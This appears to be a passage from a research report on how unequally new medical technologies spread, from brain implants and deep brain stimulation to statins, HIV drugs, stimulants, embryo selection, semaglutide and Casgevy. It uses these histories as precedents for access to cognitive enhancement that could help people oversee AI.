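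Zhang and colleagues counted 761 deep brain stimulation patients in Japan in 2018 and estimated about 450 operations a year in India. The operation was therefore about 18 times as common per person in Japan, even though Japanese numbers had been falling, perhaps because some patients chose newer treatments such as focused ultrasound. Most Indian patients pay for the operation themselves, often with help from their grown children. *Can Continuous Levodopa Delivery Be Achieved in the Absence of Intrajejunal Levodopa* spreads the cost of the operation, a rechargeable device and its upkeep over 15 years, which gives $1,833 to $2,444 a year, compared with an average Indian salary of $1,660 to $2,680.

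Shanghai twice raised the share of the deep brain stimulation (DBS) bill that public insurance covers. Patients paid less and the insurance fund paid more. After the second increase, the total bill also rose, according to Xing, Hu and He (2025), in *Research on the Impact of Adjustments in Medical Insurance Payment Proportions*. They suggest that newer, more expensive devices were part of the reason. A subsidy for brain interfaces could likewise go partly toward more expensive models.

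### Insured patients who never reach a surgeon

Willis and colleagues (2014) studied older Americans with Parkinson's disease who were on Medicare. The odds that a Black patient had deep brain stimulation (DBS) were about a fifth of a white patient's. Women's odds were about 20 percent lower than men's, and people in well-off neighbourhoods had odds about 40 percent higher than people in poor ones. Medicare leaves patients with part of the bill unless they have extra cover, so cost may explain some of these gaps, but it is unlikely to explain a fivefold one. Frassica, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *Racial disparities in access to DBS*, also found racial gaps in DBS use in American insurance claims. Frassica works for Abbott, which makes DBS devices.

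Patients seldom ask for deep brain stimulation (DBS) themselves. A neurologist has to suggest it and refer them to a specialist centre, and white men are more likely than others to be referred, according to *Access to device-aided therapies in advanced Parkinson's disease*. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed DBS centres, mostly in East Asia and Australia, 69 percent of respondents attributed limited access to too few referrals, 59 percent to patients' fear of brain surgery, and 41 percent to cost. The survey probably understates cost, because most respondents were surgeons, who don't meet patients who couldn't afford to see a neurologist. Even so, respondents in poorer countries named cost more often.

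Low referral rates also limit the use of cochlear implants. D'Haese and colleagues report that many audiologists and ear specialists don't know who qualifies. When one implant centre trained the audiologists who send it patients, referrals tripled. Advertising to the public did much less, and some places with few implants have no waiting list. About three quarters of people with the most severe hearing loss use hearing aids, so most of them have already sought help but don't get as far as surgery.

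Healthy people who wanted an implant for enhancement would not need a diagnosis, so referral would matter less. They would have to hear about the device, judge the claims made for it and find a surgeon, all of which are easier for educated people with good connections.

### How many operations surgeons could do

The world has about 73,000 neurosurgeons. *Global disparities in neurosurgical literature* reports 2.4 per 100,000 people in rich countries and 0.12 in low-income countries, a 20-fold difference. The minimum target is 0.5 per 100,000, according to *Addressing global disparities in neurosurgical workforce and access to care* (Alokozay, Haider and colleagues, 2025). Indonesia had about 0.14 per 100,000 in 2019 and the Philippines had a slightly lower rate, according to *Emphasizing the Role of Neurosurgery Within Global Health and National Health Systems*.

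If every neurosurgeon fitted one brain interface a week, or 50 a year, on top of existing work, rich countries could operate on 120 of every 100,000 people each year and would reach 1 percent of their population in a little over eight years. Low-income countries could operate on 6 of every 100,000 and would need about 167 years.

Even one enhancement operation a week is a lot to ask of a neurosurgeon. More than 13 million people a year need neurosurgery, about 180 for each neurosurgeon, and nearly four fifths of those people live in low- and middle-income countries. A surgeon in Jakarta who spent a day a week on enhancement would leave people with brain injuries and tumours untreated.

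Some neurosurgeons work at hospitals that are not equipped for implants. Memon, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of health disparities research in deep brain stimulation surgery*, found that few African countries offer DBS, and that China's richer east performs far more operations than the rest of the country. More than 100 Chinese hospitals do fewer than ten a year, which may be too few for a team to stay skilled. Munhoz (2026) notes in *Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease in Brazil* that one public centre there treated 101 patients between 2012 and 2024, about eight a year.

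None of this would stop a government or company that wanted a small enhanced team. One centre in the survey by Zhang and colleagues performed more than 200 DBS operations in 2018, so a single busy hospital could, within a year or two, give implants to the few hundred people such a plan needs. Surgical capacity limits only the other goal of enabling a broad public to check AI for itself.

Simpler technology could change these calculations. The Chinese implant that regulators approved in 2026 rests on the membrane around the brain without piercing the brain, and other companies are trying to reach the brain through blood vessels. Devices worn on the head need no surgeon, and several hundred thousand people in China already use a non-invasive interface. But electrodes outside the skull pick up much weaker and blurrier signals than implanted ones.

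### After the operation

A new DBS device does little until a specialist has adjusted its settings, usually over several months. Zhang and colleagues list a shortage of people trained to do this as one barrier to using DBS. Nearly half of the centres they surveyed offered no rehabilitation. Many stimulators run on batteries that last only a few years, and replacing them requires another operation. In China, patients pay 30 to 50 percent of the cost of treating an infected device, while in the United States the hospital usually pays.

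Cochlear implants are easier to maintain because the processor sits outside the body, so users can switch to a better one without surgery and keep the same electrodes. Brain interfaces for overseeing AI would probably go out of date quickly, since the systems they connected to would keep changing. Poorer users could fall behind after their first operation if upgrades required more surgery.

Users also depend on the maker staying in business. The American company Second Sight ran short of money in 2020 and stopped supporting its implant for blind people, leaving more than 350 users without reliable repairs, IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022. A wealthy user might pay an engineer to maintain such a device, but most people could not afford to.

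### China's price and insurance rules for brain interfaces

China has gone furthest in preparing to pay for brain interfaces. In March 2025 its national health insurer created billing categories for implanting an interface, removing one and fitting a non-invasive one (Qian, 2025, *China Sets Brain-Computer Interface Pricing Standards as Experts Warn of Hurdles Ahead*). Public hospitals there generally can't charge for a procedure until it has a category. Hubei province then capped the implantation fee at 6,552 yuan (about $900) and the removal fee at 3,139 yuan (CGTN, 2025, *Hubei sets pricing for brain-computer interface treatments*). By April 2026 Beijing and Zhejiang had similar guide prices.

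A fee of $900 pays only for the operation. Under a 2025 notice from Shanghai's healthcare security administration, the city's implantation fee covers staff and basic materials, and hospitals charge for other supplies at the price they paid, so the implant itself is extra. Shanghai lets hospitals set their own fee and, for now, excludes it from basic public insurance. Hubei's first patient under the new prices paid nothing because research funds covered the bill, according to Sixth Tone.

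In March 2026 China approved NEO, made by Neuracle, for people with paralysed hands. It was the first implanted brain-computer interface that any regulator had cleared for sale. The national insurer gave it a billing code two days later, and in September it told provinces to start setting prices for new technologies during clinical trials, as Guo (2026) reported for the business news outlet Yicai.

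Private insurers have been more cautious. By July some commercial health policies included NEO, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). In August the insurer PICC covered accidents during brain-interface surgery, but only at one hospital in Zhejiang and for certain devices, according to Yicai's *China's Invasive BCI Surgery Receives Insurance Coverage for First Time* (2026). Insurers have too few past claims to price a standard policy.

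Surgeons had fitted 14 commercial NEO implants by 5 December 2026, less than five months after the first, according to Yicai's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* (2026). That rate is about 35 a year, compared with an average of about 60 a year in the first five years of deep brain stimulation (DBS) in China. Quick approval and billing codes have not yet given NEO a faster start than DBS, though the figures cover only a few months of sales.

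### Patients and healthy buyers

All of these devices treat illness, which is why insurers pay for them. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, insurance or government money covered DBS at every centre in a developed country, while patients in developing countries mostly paid for themselves. Few public insurers would pay for a healthy person's implant. China's medical regulator defines brain-computer interface devices as equipment that connects patients with external devices (Wang, 2026, *NMPA rolls out guiding principles for brain-computer interface devices*), which seems to exclude healthy buyers. Access to enhancement in rich countries might therefore resemble access to DBS in India more than in Japan.

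Demand is harder to predict. Far more people are healthy than have Parkinson's disease, and some of them would pay a great deal to think better than their competitors. But many people disabled by Parkinson's disease refuse brain surgery out of fear, and a healthy person has more to lose. Between 2 and 3 percent of DBS patients in the survey had complications from the hardware or the surgery. A patient who can barely walk may accept that risk, but a healthy person who wants to work faster probably should not.

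If an enhancing implant cost $50,000, the amount Neuralink assumes for each operation, it would take about 70 percent of a median American household's yearly income after tax. At that price, an AI company would pay $15 million to enhance 300 of its safety staff.

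## Household surveys: who took new drugs first, and who says they would use enhancement

IVF and implant surgery are scarce partly because every patient needs hours of skilled work. A factory can make as many pills as people will buy, so drugs show how much inequality remains when supply is plentiful. Household surveys are useful evidence because they include people who never saw a doctor. They show that richer Americans took up some new drugs much faster than poorer ones, but took up others no faster.

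### Cholesterol pills

Statins reduce the risk of heart disease by lowering cholesterol. American doctors began prescribing them in the late 1980s. The physician Virginia Chang and the epidemiologist Diane Lauderdale compared three waves of a national health survey, from 1976–1980, 1988–1994 and 1999–2004. In the first, richer Americans tended to have higher cholesterol than poorer ones, which Chang attributed to eating more red meat, butter and eggs. By the last, the pattern had reversed, according to Fox News' *Statins creating a social gap in cholesterol levels*. The richest group was also 70 percent more likely than the poorest to be taking a statin.

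Cholesterol fell at every income level, but twice as much among the wealthy as among the poor, according to Medical Xpress' *Use of statins favors the wealthy, creating new social disparities in cholesterol* (2009). Chang said the findings supported the idea that statins were partly responsible for the reversal, but did not prove it.

English data suggest that statins played a modest part. Kypridemos, Bandosz and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the Contribution of Statins to the Decline in Population Mean Cholesterol*, estimated what cholesterol levels in England would have been without the drugs. Average cholesterol fell from 5.86 to 5.17 millimoles per litre between 1991–92 and 2011–12. Statins, which 13 percent of adults were taking by the end of that period, accounted for 0.19 of the fall. If 12 percent of rich Americans and 7 percent of poor ones took statins, the rich would be about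 70 percent more likely to take them. If the drugs also worked as well as they did in England, this difference in use would have lowered average cholesterol among the rich by an extra 0.07 millimoles per litre, a tenth of the total English fall. Changes in diet probably had a larger effect.

Other American evidence suggests where the gap in statin use arose. *Cholesterol treatment with statins*, based on a national survey, found that people who should have been taking a statin but weren't tended to be poorer and less educated. But among people already receiving care for high cholesterol in 2002, statin use did not differ significantly by education or poverty, though it did differ by whether they had insurance for the whole year, according to a brief from AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care research. High cholesterol has no symptoms, so people learn they have it only if they are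 tested. Poorer patients seem to have missed out mostly because they were never tested and so never got into care, though a small survey could also have failed to detect a real difference among those in care.

The American gap did not last. *Socioeconomic disparities and life's essential 8* (Sunder, Garrow and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gap in cholesterol by income or education between 1999 and 2018. Chang had predicted in 2009 that cheap generic statins could change the pattern. She thought they might help poorer people more than richer ones, because the alternative, fresh food and regular exercise, is harder to manage on a low income. However, both analyses cover 1999 to 2004, so the reversal may have been smaller than it first appeared.

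England had no such gap. By 2011–12, people in its more deprived areas were more likely to take statins than people in affluent ones, which Kypridemos and colleagues credit to the National Health Service. Patients pay nothing to see a doctor, and most people old enough to need a statin pay nothing for the prescription. Poorer people also have more heart disease, which gives doctors more reason to treat them, so their higher use of statins does not prove that they had better access.

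### Blood pressure and HIV

The economists Dana Goldman and James Smith (2005) used three American surveys covering 25 years to track the uptake of two new classes of blood pressure drug, ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers. They found no sign that better-educated people got the new drugs first. This fits the statin result for people already in care. Many people with high blood pressure already had a doctor and a daily pill, and the new drug replaced the old one.

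HIV treatment was different, although money mattered surprisingly little. Combination therapy, which attacks the virus with several drugs at once, reached American patients in 1995. *Medical Innovation and Health Disparities* (Hamilton, Hincapié and colleagues, 2022) uses half-yearly interviews with 1,201 HIV-positive men in four American cities from 1991 to 2003. Before the therapy, 9 percent of men without a college degree and 6 percent of graduates died in a given six-month period. Afterwards, the rates were 2 percent and 1 percent.

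Graduates started the therapy about five months earlier on average than other men, and 81 percent of them used it at some point, compared with 67 percent of men without a degree. Price doesn't explain this, because more than nine in ten of the men had insurance once the therapy was available, and the drugs cost them little. The therapy caused side effects such as diarrhoea, headaches and exhaustion, and men without degrees were more likely to do manual work, which is often harder to keep doing while ill than office work.

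To measure how much this mattered, Hamilton and colleagues built a model in which men decide every six months whether to take the drugs and whether to work. They used it to estimate the effect of giving each man an extra $10,000 over six months, whether or not he worked. In the model, use of the therapy rose by 81 percent among relatively healthy men without degrees who were not on it, while graduates hardly changed their behaviour. The therapy's estimated benefit to lifetime wellbeing was also larger for graduates, even though the gap in deaths had narrowed from 3 percentage points to about 1. These results depend on how well the model describes the men's choices, but the survey data alone show that free or cheap drugs did not produce equal use.

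These cases differ in what the patient had to do. Someone already being treated for high blood pressure had to do almost nothing to get a newer drug. A statin required a test and, in the United States, often a substantial payment. Combination therapy required people to keep taking drugs that might make them lose their job.

Embryo selection and brain implants are expensive and require time off work, which salaried employees can arrange more easily than hourly workers. Stimulant pills are much easier to use, but a healthy person must still find a doctor willing to prescribe them.

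Surveys of past drugs may also give too gloomy a picture. Minten (2020), in *Health Research and Inequalities in Health Outcomes*, reviewed such studies and found that most reported widening gaps, but warned that the innovations studied may not be representative. The innovations that narrowed gaps were mostly ones that everybody received. When American hospitals adopted electronic medical records, for example, newborn deaths fell most among babies of Black and less-educated parents. Neither electronic records nor grain with added folic acid requires people to choose anything, but every enhancement now available does.

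### Stimulants in term time

Stimulants are the only widely used prescription drugs with a reputation for sharpening the mind. Between 2016 and 2021, the share of Americans with employer-sponsored insurance who filled at least one stimulant prescription in a year rose from 3.6 to 4.1 percent, as Danielson, Bohm and colleagues (2023) report in *Trends in Stimulant Prescription Fills Among Commercially Insured Children and Adults*. Most of these people have been diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), so the totals mainly measure treatment.

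Marissa King, Jennifer Jennings and Jason Fletcher (2014) came closer to measuring enhancement by comparing stimulant prescriptions filled in term time with those filled in summer. An illness continues through the holidays, so a family that fills prescriptions only in term time is using the drug to help with school. Sparks (2014), in *School Stimulant Use as ‘Socioeconomic Advantage’?*, reports that their data covered nearly 4 million Americans aged 20 or under, who filled 15.7 million stimulant prescriptions between September 2007 and August 2008.

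Adolescents with private insurance were 36 percent more likely to fill a stimulant prescription in term time than in summer. Among those on public insurance for low-income families, the difference was 13 percent. In a typical school week, about 17 percent of adolescent users filled a prescription, or one every 41 or 42 days per user (King 2015, *School pressures are driving stimulant use among middle class children*). A month's supply of 30 pills lasts 42 days if a child takes one each school day and none at weekends.

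The difference in term-time use seems to come from parents rather than from doctors who recommend breaks from the drug, because it remained when King and her colleagues compared richer and poorer children who saw the same doctor. It also depended on how strictly states held schools to account for test results. In states with weak rules, richer and poorer children did not differ significantly. In states with strict rules, where children faced more academic pressure, term-time use was higher, especially among the better-off.

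King does not think parents were trying to raise test scores. In her view, strict rules create schools where some children can't cope without medication, and richer families respond to this more often. The figures are also limited as evidence about enhancement, because they show when children took stimulants, not how many children took them. A 36 percent rise in term time can mean that richer children took more of the drug during school, or that their parents were more careful to stop it in summer, so some of the gap may reflect caution about side effects.

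### Richer and poorer users

Surveys and prescription records disagree about whether richer or poorer people take stimulants more. In several places poorer people do:

- In Sweden, 2.6 percent of schoolchildren in low-income families and 1.2 percent in high-income families used ADHD medication in 2010–2012, according to *Social gradient in use of health services and health‐related quality of life*.
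- Among American children with ADHD, 32 percent of those whose parents had not finished high school received medication, compared with 11.5 percent of those whose parents had a degree, according to Medical Xpress' *Most children with ADHD are not receiving medications* (2023).
- In Quebec, ADHD medication is more common in poorer areas, and the difference has grown in recent years, according to *Prevalence, Trends and Patterns of ADHD Medication Use*.

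Elsewhere the pattern is reversed. In Los Angeles County, stimulant use among people aged 6 to 26 increased with income, from the poorest fifth to the richest, in every year from 2019 to 2021, according to *Changes in real-world dispensing of ADHD stimulants in youth*. In Australia, children's ADHD prescriptions rose tenfold between 2003 and 2022 and were most common in the wealthiest areas, according to ANU's *ADHD prescriptions are up tenfold*. When the pandemic closed schools in Ontario, stimulant use dipped and then rose more in the richest neighbourhoods than in the poorest. *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on prescription stimulant use among children and youth* suggests that parents working from home noticed their children struggling with online lessons and sought help.

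Differences in need explain much of the first pattern. *Childhood attention‐deficit hyperactivity disorder* followed 96,718 young children. At about two and a half years old, 15.8 percent of those in the least advantaged families had symptoms suggesting ADHD, compared with 4.3 percent in the most advantaged. By about age six, 0.25 percent of the least advantaged group had received medication, compared with 0.05 percent of the most advantaged. Poorer children were more likely to get the drug because they were more likely to have the condition. *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Diagnosis, Treatment, and Telehealth Use in Adults* reports that about 22 percent of American adults with an ADHD diagnosis live below the poverty line, compared with 12 percent of those who have never had the diagnosis.

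The second pattern is more likely where getting a diagnosis is expensive or takes persistence. Australia subsidises the drugs, but families usually need a specialist's diagnosis first, and many pay for it privately. If poorer people have more need for the drugs but richer people use them more, the gap in access is wider than the gap in prescriptions.

Poorer children also stop taking stimulants sooner. *Differences in patterns of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder medication use in US children* reports on a study that followed children for several years. At the start, those in families earning under $50,000 were more likely to take stimulants than those in families earning over $100,000. By the third year, they were less likely to take them and more likely to have marked symptoms but no medication. Danish women on low incomes also gave up IVF sooner, even when it was free. If an enhancement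 worked only with long-term use, comparing how many people in each group had ever tried it would understate the inequality.

The closest thing to a survey of ordinary people using stimulants for enhancement asks American teenagers whether they have taken them without a doctor's instruction, which some do for fun and others to study. In 2005, 10 percent said they had, compared with 4.7 percent in 2023, according to Psychiatric News (2025). Medical use among teenagers rose modestly and peaked at 9.3 percent in 2022. Being cheap and familiar has not been enough to make stimulants spread as enhancers. This is somewhat reassuring about inequality, but it gives less reason to hope that enhancement will spread quickly through the public without much help.

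### What people say they would do

Meyer and colleagues (2023, *Science*) surveyed more than 6,800 Americans about choosing embryos for their educational prospects. Participants imagined that they were already having IVF and could have the embryos tested safely and for free. The test would raise the child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 percent to 5 percent. About four in ten said they would be more likely than not to use it. For the same benefit, around two thirds said they would be more likely than not to use a preparation course for the college entrance exam, and roughly a third said so about gene editing.

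People under 35 and people with a degree were more willing to select embryos. Births after fertility treatment are already around six times as common among American mothers with a degree as among those without, so this gap would multiply the difference in willingness. If that ratio held for IVF alone, and graduates having IVF were a quarter more likely than other patients to select for education, births from such selection would be seven and a half times as common among graduates as among other mothers.

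Meyer and colleagues also told some participants that most people in their position used the method, and told others that few did. The first group was more willing to use it. Demand may therefore start low and rise quickly once selection seems normal. Earlier use by graduates would then matter less in the long run, if other families could afford it too.

Chin and Muhsin report that a 2025 survey by Haining and colleagues found Singaporeans significantly more approving than Americans of embryo screening and gene editing for cognitive enhancement. They link this to Singapore's competitive schools. The American stimulant data lend some support to this explanation, since well-off American parents turned to medication most where academic pressure was greatest. Chin and Muhsin also expect inequality within families, because parents who can't afford enhancement when their first child is born might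 save enough to pay for it with the second.

Americans are warier of enhancement when asked about society than when asked about their own choices. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether changing a baby's genes to make it more intelligent was an appropriate use of technology. Only 19 percent said yes, while 72 percent approved of editing to treat a serious disease the baby would be born with. Editing worries people more than selection does, which explains part of the difference from Meyer and colleagues' result. People may also disapprove of enhancement in general and still want it for their own child if other parents are using it.

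In a 2016 Pew survey, 32 percent of American adults said they would want a brain implant that made them much better at concentrating and processing information. When Pew asked a somewhat different question in 2021, 20 percent said they would want a chip that let them process information far faster and more accurately, and 56 percent thought widespread use would be bad for society. Highly religious people were more opposed.

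The public also expects access to be unequal. In 2016, 73 percent thought brain chips would increase inequality because only the wealthy would have them at first. In 2021, 57 percent thought widespread use would widen the gap between richer and poorer Americans. If those fears led governments to ban implants, people most able to travel abroad for surgery would gain an advantage. British couples who send their embryos' genetic data to American companies are already doing something similar.

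### From saying to doing

People usually do less than they say they will. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments in which researchers changed what people intended to do. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36.

Genetic testing for Huntington's disease gives a closer comparison. The disease is a fatal brain disorder, and each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it. In surveys before a predictive test existed, more than half of the people at risk typically said they would take one. Once clinics offered the test, fewer than a quarter did in most countries. This is a harsh comparison for embryo testing, because no treatment can stop Huntington's disease and many people prefer not to know, while an embryo test gives parents something they can act on. Still, it shows that people can overstate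 their interest in a test before it is available.

For embryo selection, the cost and effort of IVF probably matter more than this exaggeration. IVF accounts for about 2.5 percent of American births. If four in ten of those parents chose embryos for educational prospects, as the survey suggests, the method would reach 1 percent of births, or 0.5 percent if only half of them followed through. Use could rise well above that only if fertile couples also chose IVF. The survey did not test whether they would, because participants imagined they were already having IVF. Couples who would accept a free test may not accept weeks of hormone injections and a bill of $20,000 or more.

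Even if surveys greatly overstate how many people would get a brain implant, demand would exceed what surgeons could do. The 20 percent of American adults who said they wanted one amount to more than 50 million people. If the United States had as many neurosurgeons per person as the average rich country, and each fitted one implant a week, they would do about 400,000 operations a year. Reaching everyone would take around 130 years. If only one in ten went ahead, it would still take 13 years, and price and connections would probably decide who went first.

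## Price and patent histories: how long new drugs took to reach poorer countries

Surveys of who takes a new drug come mostly from rich countries, where companies usually sell drugs first, but most people live elsewhere. If someone invented an enhancement that worked, how long it took to reach poorer countries would determine whether most of the world's voters, regulators and auditors could use it to judge AI.

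Four treatments from the past thirty years show how much that wait can vary.

| Treatment and US launch | US price under patent | Later price in poorer countries | Years from launch to the lower price | Main cause of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV combination therapy, 1995 | $10,000 or more a year | $350 a year | 5 | Indian copies |
| Sofosbuvir for hepatitis C, 2013 | $84,000 a course | $900 a course in Egypt | under 1 | A refused patent, then licences |
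| Semaglutide for diabetes and obesity, 2017 | over $1,000 a month | $14 a month in India | 8 | Patent expiry |
| Casgevy for sickle cell disease, 2023 | $2.2 million | none yet | none yet | |

### HIV drugs

The $350 copy came from Cipla, an Indian company. Indian law at the time allowed patents on a way of making a drug but not on the drug itself, so Cipla could legally make the same molecules by its own methods. In February 2001 it offered a three-drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières at that price, and the patent holders soon cut their prices in Africa.

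Activists helped keep the copies legal. Thirty-nine drug companies had sued South Africa over a law that made it easier to import cheaper medicines. They dropped the case in April 2001 after protests by the Treatment Action Campaign, a South African patients' group, and its allies abroad. That November, World Trade Organization members agreed that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health.

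Lower prices alone did not get the drugs to many patients. At the end of 2002 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that about 50,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were on treatment, roughly 1 percent of those who urgently needed it. Even $350 was several times what many African governments spent on health per person. Donors made up the difference, mainly through the Global Fund, which began in 2002, and an American programme that started in 2003 with $15 billion over five years. By the end of 2005 about 800,000 Africans were on treatment, and by 2016 more than half of all people with HIV were, according to the UN's AIDS agency. That was 20 years after launch, but the drugs spread faster than this suggests, because WHO only began recommending treatment for everyone with HIV in 2015. By 2023 the Global Fund was paying less than $45 a year for a better combination.

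For a time, poorer countries got copies of HIV drugs that richer ones were giving up. Many African patients started on stavudine, which can damage nerves, while doctors in rich countries were moving to safer drugs. That gap later closed. American regulators approved dolutegravir, a better drug, in 2013. Its maker licensed it to generic companies the next year through the Medicines Patent Pool, which arranges such deals, and by 2017 poorer countries could buy a combination containing it for $75 a year.

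The newest HIV drug has reached poorer countries even faster. Lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year to prevent infection, went on sale in the United States in June 2025 at about $28,000 a year. Zambia and Eswatini received their first doses that November, and Indian companies have agreed to sell copies for $40 a year from 2027.

The delay before new HIV drugs reached poorer countries shrank from five years to about two, as campaigners, donors and companies built a system for licensing and buying them. A company selling cognitive enhancements could use the same kind of licence. But donors paid for HIV treatment because millions of people were dying, and they would have much less reason to buy enhancements for healthy people.

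### Hepatitis C and the value of a licence

Sofosbuvir, taken with other drugs, cures more than nine in ten people with hepatitis C, usually in 12 weeks. Gilead, an American company, launched it at $1,000 a pill. In 2014 a group led by the pharmacologist Andrew Hill estimated that a whole course would cost $68 to $136 to manufacture, so nearly all of the price depended on the patent.

In September 2014 Gilead licensed seven Indian manufacturers to sell copies of its hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir in 91 countries. The list left out several middle-income countries with many infected people, including China, Brazil, Thailand and Malaysia. Simmons, Cooke and Miraldo (2019) compared low- and middle-income countries before and after they got licences with others that had none, and found that treatment among diagnosed people increased more in the countries with licences. Governments with licences may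 also have been more interested in treating the disease. Comparing changes over time removes many of the fixed differences between countries, but it can't rule this out.

Countries without a licence had some bargaining power. Malaysia prepared to authorise copies without Gilead's consent, and in August 2017 Gilead added it to the licence. The government still authorised copies the next month, and a course came to cost about $300. Egypt had refused to grant a patent. It first bought sofosbuvir from Gilead for $900 a course, and local manufacturers later brought the price below $100. Between October 2018 and April 2019, less than six years after the American launch, the Egyptian government tested nearly 50 million adults and gave free treatment to those infected.

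Most countries did not follow Egypt. WHO estimated that only about a fifth of people with hepatitis C worldwide had received treatment by the end of 2022, mainly because nearly two thirds did not know they were infected. Healthy people would not need a diagnosis before taking an enhancing pill, so in this respect enhancement could spread faster than a cure for a disease that often goes unnoticed.

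### Semaglutide

Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that controls appetite and blood sugar. The Danish company Novo Nordisk sells it as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for obesity. It is probably the best recent precedent for an enhancing drug, because many people who could manage without it pay for it themselves.

In a November 2025 poll by KFF, an American health research group, 18 percent of adults said they had taken a drug of this type. Among Americans with private insurance and type 2 diabetes, use differed only a little by income. Eberly and colleagues (2021) found that patients in areas with median household incomes above $100,000 had 13 percent higher odds of taking one than those in areas below $50,000. Insurance matters more when the drugs are used for weight loss, because most state Medicaid programmes don't cover them for obesity. Without insurance, Wegovy and its main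 rival can cost more than $900 a month, although their makers have offered direct sales from $299, according to TechTarget.

When Novo's main patent in India expired in March 2026, more than 50 generic versions were ready, according to Jomard's *The GLP-1 Patent Split* (2026). ThePrint's *Rs 325–4,200/month* reports that at least six companies began selling theirs the next day at 1,300 to 4,200 rupees a month, compared with 8,800 and 10,850 for starting doses of Novo's two brands. Natco priced the cheapest version of its injection at 1,290 rupees ($14) and a more convenient pen at about 4,500, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ozempic Copies at $14 in India as Novo Patent Expires* (2026). In anticipation of this competition, Novo had cut the price of Wegovy by 37 percent four months before the patent expired, Business Today (2026) reported.

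By June the drugs were no longer only for the rich in India, according to *No longer just for the rich* (Mohan, 2026), but they are still not cheap for most Indians. At $14 a month, a year's supply costs 6 to 10 percent of an average Indian salary. An American paying $299 a month would spend about 5 percent of a median household's after-tax income. Although the dollar price is about twenty times lower in India, the drugs are no more affordable there.

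Prices elsewhere depend on when patents end and how many companies compete:

- **Canada:** Novo let its Canadian patent lapse by not paying a small renewal fee. On 28 April 2026 Canada became the first of the G7 countries to approve a generic, according to Health Canada's *Canada approves second generic semaglutide, the first G7 country to do so* (2026). Apotex, which makes one of the two first approved, priced it at about a third of what Ozempic costs, Global News reported.
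- **China and Brazil:** Novo was due to lose several patents in both countries in 2026, according to Close Concerns' *WHO issues new global guidelines on GLP-1 RA use for adults* (2025). It had already cut the price of higher doses of Wegovy in China by nearly half.
- **South Africa:** the regulator approved a generic from Sun Pharma, an Indian company, in July, as reported in Reuters' *Sun Pharma wins approval to launch generic Ozempic* (2026).
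- **United States:** patients will wait until at least 2031 for a generic.

Jomard writes that "the divergence is not a market accident", since patent law can make the same molecule free for anyone to make in one country and a monopoly in another. But buyers do not all switch to generics as soon as a patent ends. In the first half of 2026, Canada's two generic makers together sold about $16 million worth of semaglutide, compared with $1.49 billion for Ozempic, according to Science-Based Medicine (2026). Both started selling late in that period, so full-year figures should be quite different.

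WHO put drugs of this type on its list of essential medicines in September 2025, for high-risk patients with type 2 diabetes. WHO (2025) then conditionally recommended them for obesity, citing cost, unprepared health systems and limited evidence on long-term use. It expected that by 2030 they would reach fewer than 10 percent of the people who could benefit, and called for licences, pooled buying and lower prices for poorer countries. That forecast predates the Indian generics, so it may be too low. Verma (2026) argues in *Why generic obesity drugs are unlikely to help those who need them* that pharmaceutical companies will make access difficult for poorer countries even when the drugs are cheaper.

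Better-off patients can already buy a stronger drug, tirzepatide, made by the American company Eli Lilly. In a trial that compared the two drugs directly, people lost about 20 percent of their weight on tirzepatide and 14 percent on semaglutide. Tirzepatide is still under patent in India. The same could happen with cognitive enhancement, with poorer countries getting cheap copies of one pill just as richer ones move to a better one.

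### Casgevy

Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder in which red blood cells become rigid and block blood flow. Casgevy, the first approved treatment to use CRISPR, treats sickle cell disease and a related disorder, beta thalassaemia, by editing a patient's own blood stem cells so that they produce a healthy form of haemoglobin. A hospital collects the cells and sends them to a specialised laboratory for editing. The patient then has chemotherapy to destroy the existing bone marrow before receiving the edited cells.

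By September 2025, nearly two years after Casgevy was approved, 39 people had received its edited cells, according to CRISPR Therapeutics (2025), which developed it with the company Vertex. Another 30 received them in the last quarter of that year (CRISPR Therapeutics, 2026), bringing the total to 69. Sales then grew from $43 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $99 million in the third (The Biotech Times, *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances*, 2026). At 2025's average of about $1.8 million per patient, the first nine months of 2026 would add about 120 people, for a total near 190. The countries that have approved Casgevy have more than 60,000 eligible patients, so about one in 300 has had it.

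Price explains little of the slow uptake of sickle cell gene therapies in the United States, where about 90 percent of patients had insurance that would pay by the end of 2025, according to CRISPR Therapeutics. BioSpace's *Sickle Cell Gene Therapies Casgevy and Lyfgenia Still Lacking Traction* (2026) attributes it to the chemotherapy, the high risk of infertility, the months away from work and doctors who discourage patients from trying the treatment. An older cure, a bone marrow transplant, requires similar chemotherapy. About 15,000 Americans with sickle cell disease have a sibling who could donate, but only 1,000 to 2,000 have had the transplant. Because a laboratory makes each dose of gene therapy from one patient's cells, even experienced hospitals can treat only a handful of people a year, National Geographic reports.

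Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, is approved in 39 countries in North America, Europe and the Middle East, according to CRISPR Therapeutics' *Form 8-K* (2026), and in none in sub-Saharan Africa. About 515,000 babies are born with the disease each year, about 80 percent of them in that region, according to SciDev.Net's *Breakthrough sickle cell gene therapy a distant hope in Africa* (2026). Vertex first sought approval in six wealthy countries that by one estimate have 2 percent of the world's patients, according to the article that the Center for Genetics and Society republished. In Uganda, up to 80 percent of children with the disease die before the age of five. The government began free newborn screening only in February 2026, and families there need diagnosis and basic care long before they need gene editing.

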